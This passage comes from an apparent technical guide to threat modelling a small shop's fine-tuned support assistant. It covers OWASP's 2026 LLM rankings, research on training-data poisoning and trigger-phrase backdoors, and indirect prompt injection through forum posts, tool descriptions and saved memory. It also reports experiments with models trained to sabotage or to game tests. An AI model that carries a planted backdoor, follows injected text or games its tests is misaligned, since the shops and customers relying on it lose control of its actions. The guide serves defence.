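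The vote and the incident data disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation. Voters put prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, so it rose from ninth to seventh. The vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Invicti.

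The order depends a good deal on how the two measures are combined. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged ranks. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, would score

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5,

where a lower score is better. If both measures put sensitive information disclosure second, it would score 2 and take first place. OWASP kept prompt injection at the top, so it must have combined something finer than ranks, such as the number of votes, or used judgement at the end. Either is defensible, but it means that the first place reflects what practitioners believe, and the incident data did nothing to confirm it.

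The same caution applies to the three threats from SP 800-218A. Help Net Security explains that unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth because voters now worry more about cost, so the rise is not a measured increase in attacks. Output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though its scope grew. Invicti attributes the fall to other entries becoming more urgent, not to a reduction in the risk, so the lower rank does not make the shop's ticket screen any safer than it was in 2025.

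### Why the record holds so few prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it argues that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and that the count therefore understates the risk. This could well be true of large companies with security staff, but a low count has several possible causes, and the public records aren't enough to tell them apart.

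The obvious alternative explanation is under-reporting. Vulnerability databases mostly hold flaws in software that other people install, where a published record helps those people to update. When someone talks a shop's own assistant into a refund, the shop changes its prompt or its refund tool and has nobody to notify. It may not recognise the attack, since a hundred improper refunds look like ordinary fraud in the accounts. If this explanation is right, the risk is also larger than the count, but because attacks go unreported, which would be true of badly defended companies too.

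Classification could also hide cases of prompt injection. A hostile document might cause an assistant to send customer records to an outsider. That incident starts as prompt injection, which OWASP's rings put at the edge, and ends as disclosure, which they put at the centre, so it could fall under either. Whoever reports it will probably describe the leak, and the classifiers can only use what the report mentions.

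The remaining possible explanation for the low count is less favourable to OWASP. Successful prompt injection may do less damage than practitioners expect, perhaps because attackers find it easier to use stolen passwords or unpatched servers.

Experiments give some help with the claim about defence. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, tested attacks on models connected to outside tools in 847 scenarios. His defences lowered the average success rate from 53.7 to 12.4 percent. So defence does prevent many attacks, as OWASP's account requires. But it leaves enough for a patient attacker. If each try succeeded independently with probability 0.124, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be

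1 − (1 − 0.124)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73.

The figure is only an indication, because real attempts aren't independent and an average over scenarios doesn't describe any particular system. It suggests that filters alone would not keep incidents rare if many people were trying. Defenders would also have to notice failed attempts and block further ones, or limit what a successful attempt could do.

Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If defence is the cause, company logs should show many blocked attempts, and incidents should cluster among operators with weak defences. If incidents are under-reported, private records, such as those of insurers or firms that investigate breaches, should contain more of them than public databases do. Researchers could test for misclassification by re-sorting a sample of the 6,639 incidents by how the attacker got in. If none of these checks found more prompt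 injection, the voters would probably be overrating it.

Until someone does this work, the defence effect is a plausible guess. OWASP's reading is also lopsided, because it takes the high count for misinformation at face value but explains away the low count for prompt injection. News reports of chatbots giving wrong answers are easy to collect, so the misinformation count may be inflated regardless of how dangerous misinformation is.

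The shop doesn't need to settle the dispute, because its map already shows that text from strangers reaches an assistant that can pay out money. That justifies attention to prompt injection whatever its OWASP rank.

### What a top ten leaves out

The list doesn't describe attackers. A bored teenager, a dishonest reseller and an employee with a grievance can all poison the shop's tickets, but they differ in access and patience, and they require different countermeasures. The list also doesn't trace paths through a particular system, so it won't show that the shop's forum feeds its search index. Its rankings reflect opinion and incidents across a whole industry, not how likely each risk is for one company. A shop whose model has no tools could ignore excessive agency, ranked third, and still suffer badly from improper output handling, ranked tenth.

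Because the list has only ten entries, it also leaves out some threats. The 2026 edition has no separate entry for the misconfiguration of data pipelines, one of the seven examples in SP 800-218A. Nor does it have one for theft of the weights file from a server, although the unbounded consumption entry covers copying a model through its answers. The list deliberately excludes ordinary attacks, such as the use of a stolen staff password, so the team still needs STRIDE for those.

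Other catalogues supply some of what is missing. MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, organised by the attacker's goal at each stage, from early reconnaissance to final impact. It breaks attacks into techniques, such as poisoning training data, and links them to case studies. One covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations and that users taught to post abuse in 2016. The team can cite it to a manager who doubts that anyone would bother to attack the assistant this way. The team can also use ATLAS to break down the attack that plants a false returns policy in the shop's tickets into steps, each of which is a chance to detect it: open accounts, file tickets, wait for the quarterly update, and check what the assistant now tells customers.

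NIST's AI 100-2 E2025, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published in March 2025, describes attackers in more detail. It classifies attacks by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning they affect. In its terms, the ticket writer controls a small part of the training data and can query the model, but cannot see or change the weights. The team therefore doesn't need to plan for the many attacks in the research literature that require full access to a model. The taxonomy is a reference work, though, and people without a background in machine learning will find it slow to read.

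The OWASP AI Exchange comes closest to a method. It has separate diagrams of threats and controls for organisations that train or fine-tune a generative model and for those that use one as it is. The shop would use the first. The Exchange also sets out steps for estimating likelihood and impact, choosing a treatment, assigning responsibility and checking what suppliers have agreed to do, but the team still has to make the estimates itself. MITRE's SAFE-AI framework starts from the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 instead, matching them to AI threats and discussing the risk that remains.

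OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that act. Its ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, include tool misuse, poisoning of an agent's memory and failures that spread from one agent to another. The leaders of the 2026 LLM list told readers to move to the agentic list once a model has tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. An assistant that only answered questions would not need the agentic list. The shop's assistant has a refund tool, and quarterly fine-tuning gives it a slow kind of memory, so the team should consult both lists for the boundary between model and tools.

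The 2026 LLM list makes it easier to move between these sources than the 2025 edition did. According to Invicti, a single appendix now maps all ten entries to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and the agentic list, and records the version of each. NIST AI 100-2 E2025 isn't among the nine, so a team has to map the entries to it themselves.

A small team can't work through every catalogue for every arrow on its diagram, so it makes sense to check the whole diagram against the OWASP list first, then use ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy only for the few threats that could cost serious money or expose customers. For the shop, those would be poisoned tickets, hostile text that reaches the refund tool, and messages that run up the computing bill.

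## Training-data poisoning in the threat model

The shop's team can start its detailed analysis with the support tickets, because anyone with an account can use them to change the model. Planting or altering training examples in this way is called data poisoning. Model poisoning changes the weights directly, or the code and settings that produce them. OWASP AI Exchange separates these threats by whether the attacker works on the data, inside the developer's environment, or at the supplier of a ready-made model. The distinction is useful because different people have to respond to each threat. The staff who prepare the tickets can check them, and the staff who run the training servers can restrict who logs in. If someone poisoned the base model before the shop downloaded it, the shop can only inspect and test what it received.

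### Text planted in a search index

OWASP AI Exchange, like OWASP, also uses "data poisoning" for text that a model looks up while answering. A threat model should group hostile text of this kind with threats to the model's input, not with poisoned training data, because its effects are narrower and easier to undo. A hostile forum post affects only the conversations in which the search returns it, and the harm stops once the shop deletes the post and the copy in its index. A poisoned ticket can affect any conversation after the next update, and deleting it then does not repair the model, because the weights already hold whatever the model learned. The cause is also harder to trace, since a log of retrieved passages can lead the team to the forum post, but no log connects an answer to the tickets behind it.

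OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry recommends storing user-supplied information in a vector database, like the one behind the shop's search, so that a company can correct it without retraining. The shop could fine-tune on the tone and layout of good replies and leave facts, such as the returns period, to the help pages. The model would still pick up some facts from the tickets, but staff could correct a help page in minutes.

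### What the attacker gains

A competitor might only want the assistant to give worse answers. Someone with a grudge might want it to give wrong answers about one subject, such as returns. A fraudster would prefer a backdoor, for example one that makes the assistant approve a refund whenever the customer includes an odd phrase but behave normally otherwise.

These goals differ mainly in how easily the shop would notice the poisoning. General damage affects ordinary inputs, so OWASP AI Exchange considers it relatively easy to detect. A false returns policy appears whenever someone asks about returns, so a few test questions would reveal it. A backdoor has no visible effect until an input contains the trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include. Developers also can't find it by inspection, because there is no source code to review for it and people can't read the weights.

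STRIDE puts all of this under tampering, for which the usual countermeasures are permissions and digital signatures. Neither stops a customer who poisons the tickets, because she has permission to write them and a signature would only prove that the ticket in the fine-tuning set is the one she wrote. The label also directs attention to the ticket store, which is undamaged, rather than to the model, which changes up to three months later. If the result is an improper refund, the harm looks more like elevation of privilege. The team should keep "tampering" for people who alter stored tickets or weights without permission, and open separate entries in the threat register for people who contribute through the normal channel. Each entry should name the stage of training, as in this table.

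| Stage | Who can write there | What they need to know | What they can most easily gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-scale pretraining | Website owners, buyers of lapsed web addresses, wiki editors | Which pages developers collect, and sometimes when | A backdoor |
| Fine-tuning | Customers, staff, contractors | That the company trains on this text, and roughly what it looks like | A backdoor or a false fact |
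| Preference data | The people who compare answers | The instructions for labelling | Behaviour that the company meant to train away |
| User feedback | Any user, including one with many accounts | Which signals count as approval | A tilt towards one product or answer |
| Acquired weights and files | The model's maker, or anyone who can replace the files | Who downloads the model | Any of these, or control of the server |

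### Web-scale pretraining

Developers of general-purpose models first train them on an enormous collection of public text or pictures, a step called pretraining. The shop takes no part in pretraining but inherits its results through the base model.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get bad data into such a collection, a step that most earlier research had taken for granted. The first works on picture datasets that are only lists of web addresses with captions, because each developer downloads the pictures afresh. If the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as lapsed only if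 all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar was offering it for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of the pictures, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their addresses had lapsed. For the LAION-400M dataset, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent, or about 40,000 pictures.

The other way works on sites that anyone can edit. Volunteers on Wikipedia undo vandalism within minutes on average, but the site's regular snapshots copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could work out to the minute when an article would be copied and edit it just before. The snapshot would then keep the bad version even after volunteers repaired the live page.

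These results show that attackers could cheaply tamper with training data, but not that doing so would produce a poisoned model. Someone who buys a domain controls the images but not their captions, whereas the earlier attacks that needed only 0.01 percent of a dataset assumed control of both. Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the recommended defence, which is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each item so that a downloader can reject anything that has changed. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized picture. For snapshots, they recommended a random order or a delay long enough for editors to make corrections. The 2022 prices are out of date, but it is still worth checking whether a dataset's list fixes the content of each item or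 only its address.

Until recently, researchers usually expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a percentage is the right measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down.

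The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An earlier experiment had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent. That share of the model's 260 billion training tokens (the word fragments that models read) would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Many more people could write 250 web pages than could get 155,000 into a training set.

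The experiment stops at 13 billion parameters. The flat trend up to that size makes it reasonable to plan for a similar number of poisoned examples in larger models, but it doesn't prove that the largest commercial models are equally easy to poison. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex ones, such as misusing a tool in certain situations, need more examples. They did not put the models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive it as inconclusive. One group found that backdoors of this kind did survive, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, but it had planted the backdoors after pretraining.

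Further training on clean text seems to weaken a backdoor. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, then continued training on clean text only. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The shop can't check any of this for a base model whose pretraining it never saw. It can only keep the written assumption that nobody planted a backdoor, and treat the model's output with that unverified assumption in mind.

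### Fine-tuning on other people's text

At the fine-tuning stage, the shop controls the process, but its customers write much of the data. Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment at this stage with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained it on harmless instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and got a helpful answer. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, so leaving the training to a supplier does not remove the threat. They also cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make another model treat a chosen phrase as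 negative.

In these experiments the attacker wrote both the request and the reply in each example. A customer of the shop writes only the request, and staff write the resolution. That makes the attack harder if the shop trains the model to imitate only the staff's replies. But the assistant also attaches its own conversations to tickets. If the preparation script treats those as examples to imitate, a customer who steers the assistant into a strange answer can influence the reply as well as the request. The team should check in the script whose words the model learns to produce, because a data-flow diagram would not normally show this.

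OWASP AI Exchange lists adding clean data as a control, meant to outnumber the poisoned examples when they are few. Souly and colleagues found that it made little difference, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can make matters worse.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters. The researchers told one copy to answer everything in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on those lists, and it never answered in German. When they fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 that an ordinary copy had written for other users, the resulting model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training does not explain the change, because the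 same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. When they fixed the training set at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7 percent with 30 percent of the lists poisoned and vanished when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training favours small changes to the weights, and the model can fit the data with a smaller change by linking German to the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists, so the link never shows. Clean lists without Michael and without German rule out the task as the explanation, and only the trigger remains. In their formula, the share of the behaviour that passes to the new model is

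L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attaching the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

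L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to about 0.76. With only 100 poisoned lists among the same clean ones, c/p is 15 and L is about 0.06, so the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned lists. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 among 100,000 clean ones. The formula does not allow for the result from a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

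The researchers also tested a harmful behaviour. They used 970 examples, some of which showed a model gaming a test under an instruction that asked it to do so. After training on those examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers (harmful or hostile ones, as judged by another model) to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions asked under that instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. When only 20 percent of the 970 were poisoned and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7 percent. The rise is modest, and the researchers reported each run's highest rate during training. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data, since the rate was only 6.0 percent when the clean examples were mathematical word problems.

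Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and a tiny image classifier. For the language models they mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and they tested neither pretraining nor large models. The result is therefore a warning about method and little evidence of how likely an attack on a leading commercial model is. The warning applies directly to the shop, because its ordinary tickets are the sort of clean, similar data that strengthened the effect. If the team became suspicious of 2,000 tickets from one region, trained a test model on those alone and found nothing wrong, the same tickets could still create a backdoor when mixed with the other 48,000, so the team has to test a model trained on the full mixture.

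### Preference data and user feedback

Many developers also train on preferences. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the model learns to produce answers of the preferred kind. An attacker can poison this data without writing anything, for example by choosing the harmful answer whenever the question contains a trigger.

The known threshold is higher at this stage. According to Clarke and colleagues, earlier work found that poisoning less than about 5 percent of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that works for any harmful request. That is a lot for an outsider to poison, but it may be an ordinary workload for a member of the labelling team. If 20 people share the comparisons equally, each supplies 5 percent. Souly and colleagues also point out that studies of this kind often report a percentage without varying the mixture of clean and poisoned data,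 so the threshold could actually be a fixed number of poisoned examples. A company that collects preferences should give some comparisons to two people without telling them, and look for labellers who disagree with the others on one particular kind of question.

User feedback gives attackers an easier version of the same route. OWASP AI Exchange describes an attacker who opens fake accounts and posts positive reviews to make a recommendation system promote certain products. The shop collects no star ratings, but its staff may mark a ticket "resolved" because the customer thanked them, and only resolved tickets enter the fine-tuning set. A group of customers could then influence which examples are used for training by thanking staff for some answers and complaining about others. They would need no technical knowledge, only a guess that the shop gives more weight to satisfied customers.

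### Acquired weights and model files

A downloaded model can carry two different dangers, which the team should list separately in the register. The weights may contain a backdoor, trained in by the maker or someone upstream, that may survive fine-tuning on the shop's tickets. The files may also contain ordinary malicious code. Some formats for saving models, such as Python's pickle format, can include instructions that run when a program loads the file, so a developer can infect the training server just by loading a model to try it out.

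Scanning before use, as Booth and colleagues recommend, works well against such code, and they also suggest safer file formats. OWASP AI Exchange adds that a team can list a model's layers without loading it, look for unfamiliar custom ones, and then run the model in isolation while watching for network connections. A hash or signature shows that the files are the ones the supplier released. It should cover every file the model needs, including the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the settings and any add-on modules, because a change to any of them can change the model's behaviour.

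None of this shows what the model learned. A backdoor is part of the weights, which can be in a safe format and carry a valid signature from a supplier who may not know about it. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning models for backdoors as well as malware, but this is harder than it looks, and a clean scan should not lead the team to remove both threats from the threat model.

Someone with access to the shop's own servers could also replace the approved weights in the model registry without touching the training data. The term "tampering" fits this attack, and so do the countermeasures for it. The team should record a hash when it approves a version, and the live service should load only weights that match it.

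### What a random review would find

Suppose an attacker gets 250 bad tickets into the 50,000. The number comes from the pretraining experiments and serves as a planning figure, not a known threshold for this model. The bad tickets are 0.5 percent of the set. If a member of staff reads 500 tickets chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is bad is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.

This looks reassuring, and at a minute per ticket it takes little more than a working day. But the same 250 items among 10 million documents make up 0.0025 percent, and the chance falls to

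1 − (1 − 0.000025)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.012,

or about 1 percent. To get back to 92 percent, someone would have to read about 100,000 documents. Random reading is therefore a sensible control for a quarterly set of tickets and nearly useless for pretraining data, where the number of bad documents can stay the same while the collection grows.

Even in the small set, 92 percent is only the chance that the reader sees a bad ticket, and they must also recognise it. If a reader spots a bad ticket with probability r, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − 0.005r)⁵⁰⁰. This gives 71 percent for r = 0.5 and only 22 percent for r = 0.1. A tired reader may assume that a ticket politely repeating a false returns policy came from a customer who misread the website. The number lists in the German experiment would have got past any reader, because they contained nothing a reader could notice. Automatic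 screens have limits too. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

The shop can measure r instead of guessing it. Before a review, a colleague slips 40 harmless decoys into the reader's copy, such as tickets that repeat a made-up policy. If the reader flags 8, r is about 0.2 and the review has roughly a 39 percent chance of catching the attack. The estimate will probably be too high, since a real attacker may put more effort into blending in. The decoys must be removed before training.

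After the reader finds one bad ticket, 249 others remain. The reader needs a way to trace that ticket to the account behind it and to find every other ticket with the same wording or sender.

### From the threat to requirements

Booth and colleagues address this in PW.3, a practice that is not in version 1.1 of the SSDF. It consists of three tasks for confirming the integrity of data before using it for training, testing, fine-tuning or alignment.

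PW.3.1, rated High, recommends analysing the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, and reducing any risks found. It recommends verifying where the data came from, when that is known, and using suitable methods such as anomaly detection and filtering. It also suggests having a person examine the data. Homogeneity, meaning too much sameness, deserves more attention than it usually gets, because 250 tickets by one author tend to resemble each other. Searching for near-identical passages across different accounts takes little effort and might find more than the random reading would.

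OWASP AI Exchange describes more elaborate checks. One group of methods looks at a model's internal activity, where examples with a trigger may form their own cluster. Another method, Reject on Negative Impact, measures how each example affects the model's performance and drops the harmful ones. The findings of Clarke and colleagues suggest a weakness in this method, because an example's effect can depend on the rest of the set. All these checks need a threshold. If it is strict, the shop throws out rare but genuine tickets, and the assistant gets worse at unusual problems. OWASP AI Exchange proposes two thresholds, one for removing a ticket and a lower one for sending it to a person.

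PW.3.2, rated Medium, calls for tracking the provenance (origin) of all data and documenting which data has no known origin. For each ticket, the shop could record the account and its age, the channel, who wrote the reply, who marked it resolved, when the script copied it and a hash of its content. The record does not prove that a ticket is honest, but it lets the team set limits on contributors and later remove everything from a suspect account. Records do nothing by themselves, as OWASP AI Exchange says of similar inventories of a model's components, so the training program should refuse any ticket with an incomplete record.

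Limiting how many tickets each contributor can supply makes it harder for an attacker to reach the number needed. If each account may supply at most 5 tickets a quarter, supplying 250 in one quarter requires 50 accounts. Opening 50 accounts is easy, so the limit works better if the shop accepts tickets only from accounts with a completed order. At $20 an order, the attack then costs $1,000, although an attacker could return the goods. The shop should therefore count only orders that are past the returns period. The drawback is that new customers' problems reach the fine-tuning set a few weeks late, but the delay also gives staff more time to spot a wave of strange tickets. Carlini and colleagues recommended a delay for snapshots that works in the same way.

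PW.3.3, also rated Medium, is to include adversarial samples in the training and testing data. For the shop, these would be tickets written like attacks, each paired with the reply the assistant should give, such as a false claim about returns followed by a polite correction. Booth and colleagues also recommend controlling how these samples are used. If a script drops the corrections and keeps the claims, the shop will have poisoned its own model.

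It also helps to remove features that could act as triggers. When Clarke and colleagues took the names out of all their examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Replacing customers' names in tickets with a neutral placeholder also improves privacy, but it will not stop an attacker who uses a product code or a turn of phrase as the trigger. The researchers left the wider idea of standardising data from different sources to future work.

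Each requirement needs a test that the shop can run on its own systems:

| Requirement | Test | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Every ticket has a complete record of origin | Blank one field in a test copy and check that training refuses to start | An honest record of a dishonest customer |
| No account supplies more than 5 tickets | File 50 from a dummy account and count how many reach the set | An attacker with many paying accounts |
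| The model imitates only replies that staff wrote | Trace 100 training examples back to their authors | A staff member who repeats a customer's false claim |
| Readers review 500 random tickets | Plant decoys and count how many they flag | Tickets with nothing visibly wrong |

### Testing the retrained model

Checks on the data will miss some poison, so the team also has to test what the model learned. Staff should write a set of test questions and correct answers and never use them for training. Taking the questions from the tickets would be easier, but an attacker's tickets could then end up in the test, and a model that had learned the false policy would be marked correct for repeating it. Each quarter the team puts the same questions to the old and new versions of the model and reads every answer that changed. This should catch general damage and false facts about important subjects.

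The test questions will not catch a backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. The team can add likely triggers to the questions and see whether the answers change. The fine-tuning set is the best source of candidates, since an attacker who planted the trigger there had to repeat it. Phrases, codes and names that appear far more often than usual, or only in tickets from a few accounts, are worth trying. The team cannot try every possible trigger, though, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences alone.

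It is uncertain how close a guess must be to the trigger to expose the behaviour. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly left the model's behaviour normal, so a near miss would usually have revealed nothing. In the test-gaming experiment by Clarke and colleagues, an instruction similar to the trigger brought out part of the behaviour: about 10 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 15.7 percent under the exact wording. Detecting behaviour this rare also takes many attempts. With 20 answers per candidate, the team would expect about 3 bad ones with the exact trigger and about 1 from a normal model, which is too small a difference to be conclusive. With 200 answers, it would expect about 31 and 9.

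Open-ended testing does find some problems. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested the company's pre-release model audit. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained those three models to hide the sabotage, and five models is a small sample. A backdoor stays hidden without any effort from the model, because the behaviour doesn't happen until someone supplies the trigger. A clean result from such an audit therefore lowers the probability of open misbehaviour much more than that of a backdoor.

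Because no test can rule out the fraudster's backdoor, the refund tool's own checks remain the main protection against it. With those checks in place, an attacker who uses the secret phrase can get only a refund that the rules already allow.

### Being able to go back

If the team finds poisoning after release, it needs to restore an earlier model quickly. Booth and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to return to a previous version. They also suggest preparing to continue by other means, which for the shop would mean temporarily sending all conversations to staff. Someone has to have the authority to make that decision on a weekend. The criteria could be as simple as two confirmed cases of the same false answer that the previous version does not give, or any refund that the team traces to a repeated phrase.

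Last quarter's weights may also be poisoned, since the attacker may have started earlier. If the shop begins each quarter's fine-tuning from the original base model, poison in the spring tickets won't affect the summer version unless the same tickets are used again. If it continues from the previous quarter's weights, the spring poison carries forward and may not wear off, given the uneven fading in the German-switching experiment. Starting from the base model is the better design here. The shop would still keep about four earlier versions, each with the exact tickets used to train it.

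Keeping those sets matters because Booth and colleagues note that reviewing training data afterwards can help identify root causes. Once the team knows the strange answer, it can search the stored tickets for its wording, find the accounts involved, remove everything they supplied and train again. The cost of doing so counts towards the threat's impact. OWASP AI Exchange also describes ways to repair a poisoned model without starting over. One method, selective amnesia, makes a model forget both its job and any backdoor, then reteaches the job from a small amount of clean data. The team doesn't need to know the trigger. OWASP AI Exchange cites a speed about 30 times faster than training from scratch, but this was measured on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. For a shop with a clean base model and a record of its tickets, retraining is more dependable.

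## Malicious code and unwanted content in inputs and outputs

A poisoned ticket does harm by changing the model's weights. Hostile text can also do harm without changing them, if the model reads it during a conversation and passes it on. Suppose a customer types some web-page code into the chat and asks the assistant to repeat it. The assistant copies the code into its reply and attaches the conversation to a ticket, which an employee opens in a browser. If the ticket screen inserts the text into the page unchanged, the browser runs the code with the employee's login. Any component that acts on a model's output in this way is called an output sink.

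A team that reviews inputs and outputs separately can miss this path. Code does nothing in a chat message, so the developers of the chat box have little reason to worry about it, and the developers of the ticket screen may assume that the shop's own assistant writes safe text. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a conduit for attacks on the software around it, and matches OWASP's 2025 categories to the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of software flaws. Improper output handling corresponds to a failure to encode output, and excessive agency to a missing authorisation check. Security testers were looking for both long before language models existed. Only misinformation had no counterpart. Once someone has noticed the path, the shop can therefore use familiar tests at the end of it.

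### How hostile text gets in

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat herself. The damage depends on which permissions the assistant has that she lacks. If every tool acts only with her permissions, she might get the assistant to promise a discount or write a rude reply that she can post online, but she can't access anyone else's order. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in something the assistant reads for another person, such as a forum post, and the assistant follows it with that person's permissions.

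Indirect injection also reaches more people than direct injection for the same effort. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the report Anthropic released with the model) gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which threatens every AI agent that summarises it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for such agents, describes indirect injection as needing fewer resources and being more resilient than direct injection. It warns that even a moderate success rate leads to more successful attacks as agents handle more material on their own. In the shop example, a forum post can sit for months until someone asks a question that leads the agent to read it.

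People may not notice hostile text if it is white lettering on a white page, part of a file's description field, or small print in a picture that a model can read. If the shop let customers attach photos of damaged goods, the attachments would add an entry point to the map. One remedy is to convert each document to an image and give the model only the text that a person could read there. This removes hidden fields but does not stop visible instructions.

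Attachments can also carry ordinary malware, which doesn't depend on the model. A document may exploit a flaw in the program that extracts its text, or cause harm when a staff member opens it. The shop should scan uploads, extract their text in an isolated process without network access, and show staff a converted copy instead of the original.

Tools also add text to a model's input. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting assistants to outside services, gives each tool a description that the model reads before deciding whether to use it. Whoever runs the service can put instructions in that description. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven programs that use the protocol and found that five did not automatically check the descriptions. If the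 shop connected its assistant to a courier's tracking service, the courier would also be writing text that the model reads. A developer should read the description when the shop adopts the tool and again whenever it changes.

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and an injected instruction can be saved in them. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hostile web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made the app send him the contents of later conversations. The shop's assistant has no such memory, but its tickets can also preserve an injected instruction. If staff summarise tickets with an AI tool, a message that had no effect in Monday's chat can reach that tool on Thursday. The shop should store each passage's author with the text, so that the summariser's developers can tell a customer's words from a colleague's.

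### Why a filter cannot catch everything

A filter that screens text before the model reads it has to judge what the text means, because instructions and data reach the model in one stream. An attacker can disguise a malicious request by translating it, placing it in a story, or splitting it between two posts that look harmless separately. Honest text also often contains instructions, such as one customer's good advice to another to "ask support for a refund and quote the batch number".

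Suppose each of the 20,000 daily conversations retrieves three passages and 10 of these 60,000 passages are hostile. A filter that catches 99 percent of hostile passages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would raise about 10 correct alerts and 600 false ones a day. Checking them at a minute each would take about ten hours a day, so the shop would have to drop flagged passages automatically, which would give some customers worse answers. The filter is still worth having because it stops crude attempts and records them.

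OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list and advises designers to assume that hostile text will eventually get past the model's instructions. It recommends limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

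### How often injection succeeds

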